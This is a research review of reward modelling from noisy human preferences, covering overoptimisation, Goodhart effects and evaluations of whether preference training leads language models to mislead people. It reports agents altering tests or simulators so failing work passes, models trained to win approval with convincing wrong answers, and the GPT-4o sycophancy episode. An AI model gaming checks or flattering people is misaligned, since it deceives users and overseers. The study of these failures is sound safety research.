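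Automatic estimates of label noise vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the error-detection program Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. A flagged label is suspicious but not confirmed to be wrong. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports, so they seem to have judged each response separately. That procedure could flag a mediocre response that won only because its rival was worse, even though the original comparison was correct.

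Evaluators also may not hold their preferences firmly. Wu asked participants to explain some of their choices, but four times showed each participant the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. In 91% of these cases, the written explanation did not mention the swap. This does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swaps came after the participants had chosen. Also, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. But a person who can justify either response could easily have picked the other one.

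### Reward models trained on noisy labels

Wu also measured how flipped labels affect a reward model. He flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF training labels at random and trained two models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. He then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses halved at an estimated flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The flip formula predicts that small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25% and large gaps at lower rates. The smaller model fits this prediction, but the larger one was more robust than the formula can explain.

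As in the springs experiments, accuracy was a poor guide. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its predicted winner changed in 11% of pairs. Most of those changes offset one another, with some wrong predictions becoming right and slightly more right ones becoming wrong. (Some of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs.)

The effect of label errors depended heavily on which pairs were mislabelled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Real evaluators also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so an average error rate could understate the harm. But this test was harsher than real life because it reversed every label in the group, whereas people who cannot tell two responses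 apart would still be right about half the time.

Noise also made the models rely more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Used as an objective, such a model would systematically favour longer answers, so its errors would not average out.

Other experiments found less damage. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a share of their graded labels with random grades and measured average accuracy on RewardBench:

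| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Moving labels up or down by one grade did even less harm. When every label had moved by one grade, accuracy was 84.6%, slightly above the result with clean labels. These results conflict with Wu's less than they seem, because a random grade still favours the right response almost half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels reverses at most about 25% of them. Accuracy was also the measure least sensitive to noise in his experiment.

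Wu also cites *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), which found that reward models appear robust when fewer than 30% to 40% of labels are flipped at random. Large datasets probably help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the main trend still held with a slightly looser fit. A hospital with 448 labels has far less data to average out mistakes.

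The effect of wrong labels also depends on the type of training. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites earlier work in which 10% of wrong labels significantly degraded a learned controller. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, every preference-based method performed worse on the simulated four-legged robot as the noise approached 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a different kind of label, the reference answers a program uses to check a language model's solutions. It found no safe level of error. Accuracy was measurably lower when 20% to 30% of the answers were wrong, and it fell by 11.4% on a difficult mathematics test when all of them were wrong.

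Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of the evaluator. They varied the error rate from 5% to 38% on 40,000 labels and, in separate tests, varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They judged each learned model by having it choose the best of 500 responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model did better than a simpler classifier when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it lost more of its performance as errors increased.

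The choice of pairs also mattered. Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses to each question and found that reward models trained on comparisons of only the middle two often failed to improve the responses selected. Comparing the best with the worst worked much better. Evaluators' answers about nearly identical plans will be close to random, so collecting more of them may be a poor use of evaluators' time.

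### Labels from a weaker model

Some developers make up for a shortage of human labels by having an AI model label examples. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns from human labels and then labels new pairs for a larger one. The small model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar examples, so its errors are not random.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether the larger models could apply what they had learned to other preference datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and large models of 8 billion. A large Qwen model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, as labelled by a small model, beat that small model by 1.48 percentage points on the same dataset, but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

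Some models did worse than their labeller on new data. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was 0.33 points better than its small labeller on that dataset but 2.61 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data, even though Le and colleagues designed the training method to improve transfer. The same model was 4.69 points better on UltraFeedback, so a change of dataset does not always hurt. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the smallest differences might not appear if the experiment were repeated. But a hospital that tested its learned objective only on judgements from quiet months would run a similar risk of worse results in busy ones.

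Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, compared four training procedures on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and calculated the share of the larger model's errors in which it was confident while the small model was close to undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure uses only confidence scores and does not involve intent. Of the quantities they examined, the variance of the larger model's scores had the strongest association with these errors, but an association across four procedures and two datasets does not establish that the variance causes them.

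Confident errors of this kind are especially harmful in a trade-off against J. If evaluators are evenly split between two plans, neither is more acceptable overall, and the planner should choose the more efficient one. If a learned objective wrongly scores the less efficient plan 3 units better, the planner could give up as much as 3 units of efficiency without any gain in acceptability.

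## When does harder optimisation lower acceptability itself?

Harder optimisation lowers acceptability once the search finds errors in the learned objective faster than it finds better decisions. Until then, a planner who gives up efficiency usually gets a more acceptable decision in return, but afterwards the planner loses both efficiency and acceptability. Optimising harder can mean comparing more options, training a system for longer or running a solver to the exact optimum.

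Research on this usually uses scores where higher is better. The learned score is the one the optimiser can compute. The true value is the evaluator's actual opinion, so it rises as the unacceptability score R falls.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways in which optimising a measure can make it diverge from its goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied the distinction to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

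- Regressional: the score is the true value plus noise, so the top-scoring option is partly lucky. If a planner scores 100 hospital plans, the winner is probably one that the model overrates.
- Extremal: a pattern that holds among ordinary options breaks down among extreme ones. Longer answers may be better within the range that people compared, but a model that learned this will also favour answers that go on for pages.
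- Causal: a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.
- Adversarial: someone or something that gains from a high score manipulates the measure. A hospital manager who knows that the planner avoids full wards could under-report free beds in order to receive fewer patients.

Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial behaviour in their experiments, because their models were not capable of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites more recent reports of AI agents that modified the tests meant to check their code.

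In some cases, even mild optimisation does harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned score as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is true acceptability, s is a feature that the training data reward although it contributes nothing, and α measures how closely the score follows q. Suppose evaluators would accept plan A 80% of the time and plan B 60% of the time, but B comes with a neater map, so s is 1 for B and 0 for A. With α at 0.7, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.72. A planner who tossed a coin would get an acceptable plan 70% of the time, while one who maximised the score would always choose B and get 60%.

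### Why the winner disappoints

The regressional case has an exact solution when everything is normally distributed. Let an option's learned score be U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an independent error. Both average zero, with variances σ_V² and σ_X². The average true value of the options that score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of V from U. That slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. The covariance equals σ_V² because the error is independent of V. When V and the error have equal variance, the slope is one half, so an option is worth half its score on average.

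Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 options, and V and X each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen option scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. Without noise in the scores, the planner would have picked an option worth about 2.5.

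| Options compared | Winner's learned score, normal noise | Winner's true value, normal noise | Winner's true value, rare gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With normal noise, the score overstates the chosen option's true value by more as the search covers more options, but that true value keeps rising. In the last column, the errors are of a different kind: the score is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000 and grossly wrong for the remaining one. These errors are so large and varied that the option with the largest error is always chosen, whatever it is worth. A search through 100 options usually includes no such errors and does very well. A search through 10,000 almost certainly includes several, and the option it selects is no better than one picked at random.

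Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

With normal noise the curse does not reduce acceptability, but it can lead the planner to give up too much J. Suppose one unit of true value is worth one unit of J, and the winner among 100 options is 3 units worse on J than an average option. Its score of 3.5 seems to justify the loss, but its true value is only 1.8. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average by an amount that reflects its noise, which here means halving every score. The same option still scores highest, but its corrected score no longer justifies losing 3 units of J.

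### Why optimisers reach decisions nobody has judged

The decisions that people compare are mostly fairly ordinary, whereas the highest scores tend to lie towards the edges of the feasible set.

Suppose a plan has one adjustable quantity, u, and its true value is 4u − u². The value rises until u reaches 2, falls back to zero at 4 and is negative after that. Evaluators have compared only plans with u between 0 and 1. The straight line that best fits the true values in that range is 3u + 0.17, which is never off by more than 0.17 there and ranks all those plans correctly. If the constraints allow u to go up to 5, the optimiser will choose 5, where the line predicts a value of about 15 but the true value is −5. If J also rises with u, the plan is worse in both true value and J than one with u at zero.

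In large problems, a plan can be very unusual even if no single part of it looks odd. Suppose plans have 100 independent features, each normally distributed across the labelled sample. An optimiser that finds a small advantage in raising every feature might raise each by half a standard deviation. The sum of the features would then be five standard deviations above its average. Fewer than one in three million plans drawn from the same distribution would have a sum that high.

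### When accurate models choose badly

The straight-line model had perfect label accuracy on the plans people compared, so low training error does not guarantee a good choice. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem in the design of proteins, materials and machines, where researchers often have to choose a new design using a fixed set of past test results.

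Lyu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a model ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The limit is the sum of the model's error on the training pairs, an allowance for the model's flexibility, another for the limited number of designs, and the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter for finding the best design. Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks the two allowances but not the mismatch, which they identify as the main source of error. They also find that when the best designs lie too far from all the data, no method that relies on the data alone can avoid over-optimistic predictions.

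Their analysis favours training on rankings over exact values, which supports using a ranking loss in the hospital experiment. When a model is trained on exact values, part of the training goes towards predicting how bad the bad designs are, although the optimiser will never choose them.

A model with a very low ranking error can still lead an optimiser to a disastrous choice. Suppose a model ranks a million plans perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. It still orders 99.9998% of pairs correctly, because the worst plan appears in only two of every million pairs, but an optimiser that searches all the plans will choose that plan.

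A limit on the largest error gives much better protection. If the learned score of every feasible decision is within ε of its true value, the chosen decision is at most 2ε worse than the best one:

1. The best decision's learned score is at most ε below its true value.
2. The chosen decision's learned score is at least as high as that.
3. The chosen decision's true value is at most ε below its own learned score.

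A low average error can also be enough if the search compares few options. Choosing the best of N random options makes any option at most N times as likely to be selected as in a single random draw. The average error of the selected options is therefore at most N times the average error of all options. If the average error is 0.01, the best of 10 options will be off by at most 0.1 on average, but for the best of 1,000 the limit is 10.

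### Measuring how far a policy has moved

For a system that chooses among many possible outputs, researchers often measure the amount of optimisation by how much its choices have changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original policy chooses option x with probability Q(x) and the optimised policy chooses it with probability P(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

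The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the original policy chooses each of four plans a quarter of the time, a policy that chooses one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% has a KL of 0.45. A policy that always chooses the same plan has a KL of ln 4, or 1.39.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest learned score. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from the original model as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Multiplying the number of answers by ten adds at most about 2.3.

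KL measures every change in behaviour, including changes unrelated to quality. A model that starts using a new turn of phrase can have a high KL even if its answers are no better or worse. KL also doesn't suit a hospital planner that always returns one exact plan, because a random sampler would almost never have produced that plan. A measure of the distance between plans would have to replace it.

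### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues wanted more measurements than was practical with human labels, which were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without label noise, and they kept 10% for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements. They optimised against a smaller model and scored the results with the large one to measure how true value changed as optimisation went on.

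They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the change in true value:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods. In both formulas, α sets how fast the true value rises at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. The peak is where the slope is zero:

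- For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β).
- For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1).

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, where the true value is 1.25 above its starting point. That distance is a KL of 6.25, or the best of about 1,400 answers. At twice that distance, all of the improvement is lost. In reinforcement learning, the improvement lasts until about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reinforcement learning also needs a much higher KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods.

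They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. This test is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They attribute the gradual fall mainly to extremal effects, which arise as the answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Their reason is that simple regressional noise would only have slowed the rise.

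More labels and larger reward models both improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted labels little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers hardly changed the KL at which the true value peaked. Penalising KL during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true value at any given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

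These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, so the coefficients and peak positions are of historical interest only. But the rise and fall also appears in later work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it across different training methods and model sizes. In a best-of-n experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, while the learned score kept rising.

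The hospital experiment shows only the end of such a curve, because the solver went straight to the optimum of the learned objective. The occasional negative ΔR could therefore come from overoptimisation or from an objective that was wrong from the start. Solving the problem repeatedly, each time allowing the plan to move further from the nominal one, would distinguish the two, because overoptimisation would make R fall and then rise.

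### How much improvement can a set of labels support?

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no simple formula for its effect. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the average improvement cannot exceed

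σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the freedom to move away from the original policy or the information in the labels. The proof treats the two separately.

For the divergence budget, the derivation starts from a policy that ignores true values, so its answers are of average true value. An inequality for KL divergence implies that a policy within divergence K of this one can improve on that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

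The second limit comes from counting the answers that the labels cover. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM will be relevant to a given question. The labels contain no information about answers that were not compared, so choosing one of those gives only an average result. The policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant answer that was compared. The limit is the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws.

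For large budgets, a policy can get to within a factor of √2 of this ceiling. If the evaluators compare every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers, the labels give a complete ranking of the group, and the policy can reach this level by choosing from that ranking.

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, because of the logarithm and the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The formula also suggests a KL budget of around ln(pM), which means searching roughly as many options as there are relevant comparisons. Both results are rough guides, because the model assumes that learning the value of one answer reveals nothing about the value of another. A hospital planner can generalise between similar plans and so might need fewer labels.

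The theory alone does not predict that harder optimisation lowers true value. In the proof, an answer's learned score is its expected true value given all the labels, the same correction that removes the optimiser's curse. On average, the answer the policy chooses is then worth its score, so searching harder cannot make the result worse. Running out of information would make true value level off. For true value to fall, the learned score must overrate some answers given the evidence, as a trained neural network easily can.

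To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the evaluator and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its judgements. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding questions, each with 300 comparisons. They searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average true score reached with each smaller model.

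With noiseless labels and the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. One based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so this test does not establish the exact form. For the two larger models, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M.

The square-root curve explained about 95% to 96% of the variation even when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although ln M fit slightly better for the smallest model.

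These results come from one model imitating another, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. They also used the evaluator's true scores to find the best number of answers to search. A developer who has only the learned score cannot see where the true score peaks, and may search too few answers or too many.

### When a KL penalty fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually maximises the average learned score minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the initial model. This penalty is meant to keep the system close to behaviour that the reward model can judge reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

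Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x². One answer in a million scores above 1,000, and those answers score 2,000 on average. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 20, with a KL of only 0.08. A policy that produces answers scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 times gets the same increase with a KL of only 0.0013. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a KL of 200.

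If these scores are high only because of errors that are independent of quality, the extra answers are no better than average. The policy then has an excellent learned score and hardly any penalty, but its true value has not improved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They claim only that the penalty does not rule out such a policy, not that training will always lead to one.

Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. Their scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were close to a normal distribution. There was also a search for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed strings that would raise the score more.

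Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the opposite happens, and true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that better answers always exist. Gao and colleagues measured declines instead. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those reward models depended on quality, and that the texts with the most inflated scores also had features people dislike.

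Their own example shows that unbiased errors are not enough. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of options with true values between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But someone looking for a score of 10 is far more likely to find a mediocre option with a huge error than one that is really worth 10. However high the required score, the average value of the options that reach it stays at or below about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the formula for normal tails gives 1.)

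### Does enough optimisation always end in disaster?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They compare an agent that acts at random, like a robot with an untrained control network, with one that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective. The first achieves nothing but does little harm, while the second can do enormous harm. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values these two agents achieve.

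In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and has to minimise outages while its software passes simulation tests. Safety systems cause many outages by shutting equipment down, so the agent relaxes the safety limits and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both strategies once someone had noticed them, but it is difficult to forbid every such strategy in advance.

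The main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about what the designer wants:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × (bits needed to identify a safe outcome)

Attainability is the average chance, across the situations a capable agent might face, that it could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome with the highest average. The second factor is a simplified reading of a KL divergence between the safety threshold and the result of optimising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and that result is 0.001, the factor is about 4 bits. When even the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a million, the designer must supply about 4 million bits, because the objective has to identify a safe alternative for each of a vast number of situations. A preference label carries at most one bit, so supplying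 them would take at least 4 million comparisons.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad teaches the agent nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. The theorem does not cover an agent that can generalise between groups, as people do. It also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and never corrects it.

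The theorem matters little for a hospital planner with a known list of feasible plans. If the outcome is the plan itself, the planner can bring about any outcome on the list with certainty, so attainability is 1 and the minimum is about 4 bits. The theorem applies to agents that act in a world too varied for anyone to list the outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some learned objective by some limited amount will do better than acting at random, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. The proof does not show the designer how to find that amount.

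### When harder optimisation stays harmless

Any one of several conditions is enough to keep acceptability from falling. The simplest is that the score measures the goal itself. In the *Proof-Carrying Cognition* experiment, the true score kept rising as the search grew, reaching 0.83, when the verifier ran the candidates instead of predicting their quality. However, few people would accept a comparable test of whether a hospital plan is fair.

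True value also keeps rising when errors are independent and light-tailed, though less than the learned score. This condition is hard to confirm because the errors that matter occur among options too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Capping scores removes heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can create a new fault. For example, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

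Alternatively, the learned score could equal the expected true value given all the evidence. At worst, the expected true value would then level off as the search got harder. Reward models trained in the usual way are not guaranteed to have this property, particularly for options unlike their training data.

Finally, the constraints could keep every feasible decision close to those that people have judged. In the one-variable example, a limit of u ≤ 1 would have made the straight-line model safe, since the optimiser would have chosen u = 1, with a value of 3. The limit would also have ruled out u = 2, where the value is 4.

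All these conditions protect acceptability rather than efficiency. The speed-only controllers in the springs experiment showed no sign of overoptimisation, no matter how much force they used.

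## Does human approval part from measured performance in language models?

Human approval and measured accuracy diverged in several experiments with language models, usually when evaluators could not easily check the answers. In other experiments both rose, so training on preferences does not always reduce accuracy.

For a language model, the reward model is the learned objective, and the model trained to score well on it corresponds to the learned solution. Acceptability is measured by people's ratings of how helpful or correct an answer seems. Nominal performance is checked accuracy or task success, and higher values are better.

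The analogy with a hospital planner is incomplete because a solver can find the plan with the lowest J, but nobody can compute the most accurate language model possible. Researchers compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which was not optimal. The proof that ΔJ cannot be negative therefore does not apply, and preference training can raise accuracy.

Approval is also harder to separate from performance. A hospital evaluator can knowingly prefer a fairer allocation that costs more, whereas someone who marks a wrong answer as correct gives up accuracy without knowing it. It is easiest here to defend the view that human judgement is the fallible measure, because the evaluator's judgement can be checked against an answer key.

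### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used real evaluators to compare approval with correctness. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are weak by current standards, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time for most people to read the whole passage. In the programming task, which used problems from the APPS collection, an evaluator had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. The 35 reading evaluators were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the 10 programming evaluators were students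 who knew Python well. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and the other on human judgements of answers to the same kind of reading question. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

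| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. For the Chatbot Arena setting, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points.

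The evaluators' error rates show how little correctness came to matter to their approval. About half the answers in the reading task were right, so the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones is roughly 1 minus twice the error rate. With the Chatbot Arena reward, this difference fell from about 18 percentage points to 4. With the other reading reward, it fell from about 14 points to −17, so evaluators became more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one.

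The evaluators did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and their average time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. The trained reading model made up or selected evidence that people found more convincing. One program by the trained coding model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made its mistake easy to find.

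Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, so better performance does not guarantee approval either. On the reading task, this reward did not encourage better explanations, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure as a result.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found faults in the training code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that, according to a check they ran with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was right. When they reran the original code, the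 trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it. When they went back to the cut passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn. Llama 3.1, the added reasoning or some smaller fix must explain why accuracy stopped falling.

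This replication covers only the Chatbot Arena setting. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have judged the corrected model's answers more reliably. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model.

Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that withholding the passage simulated people who have no time to check long sources. Some real labelling is probably like that, but on this reading the experiment shows what happens when the reward cannot depend on the facts, and is weak evidence about preference training in general. The human results still apply to the models that Wen and colleagues trained. In one setting,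 evaluators who did have the passage and three minutes to use it approved about 70% of the wrong answers.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began replacing the update with the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice is usually called sycophancy.

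OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the delivery routes that combined past habits with distance, changing the weights can reverse which option scores higher even if the separate scores stay the same.

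Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The results suggested that people liked it, and tests on fixed sets of questions also generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

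The episode shows that genuine approval can mislead a developer, but it provides no measure of any loss of accuracy, because OpenAI published no figures for approval or accuracy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It is therefore unknown how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal.

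### What wins votes

Votes between anonymous models give a better idea of how much people reward flattery. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by the research recruitment company Prolific, covers 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. For each vote, a member of the public in Britain or the United States talked to two of 51 models about whatever they liked and chose a winner. A language model then scored features of each conversation so that Prolific could estimate how each feature affected the vote.

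| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Each odds ratio shows how a side's odds of winning change when it has a one-standard-deviation advantage in that feature. The last column converts the middle one into a probability. People rewarded answers that achieved their goal more than answers that flattered them, and longer answers were slightly less popular. Answers that expressed an appropriate amount of doubt also did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91.

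The logarithm of 1.28 is about 2.2 times the logarithm of 1.12, so if the effects keep adding up at that rate, an answer could make up for being one standard deviation less useful by being 2.2 standard deviations more flattering. Optimisation might still favour flattery, because adding praise to a poor answer is much easier than improving the answer.

A reward model trained on the raw votes would learn to reward flattery even more. On the logarithmic scale of the Bradley–Terry model, the effect of flattery across all votes is about 2.5 times the effect after allowing for model strength. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to flatter. This is puzzling, because weak models lose more often, which should make flattery look less effective in the raw votes. The larger raw effect would make more sense if the models that flattered more also tended to win for other reasons.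 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such a bias in preference data carries over to the trained model's behaviour.

The length result differs from some older evidence. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on votes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website, produced longer answers of lower quality. Both results could be right, because the voters and tasks were different. A reward model can also favour length more than the people who labelled its data do, as Wu's models did when he added noise.

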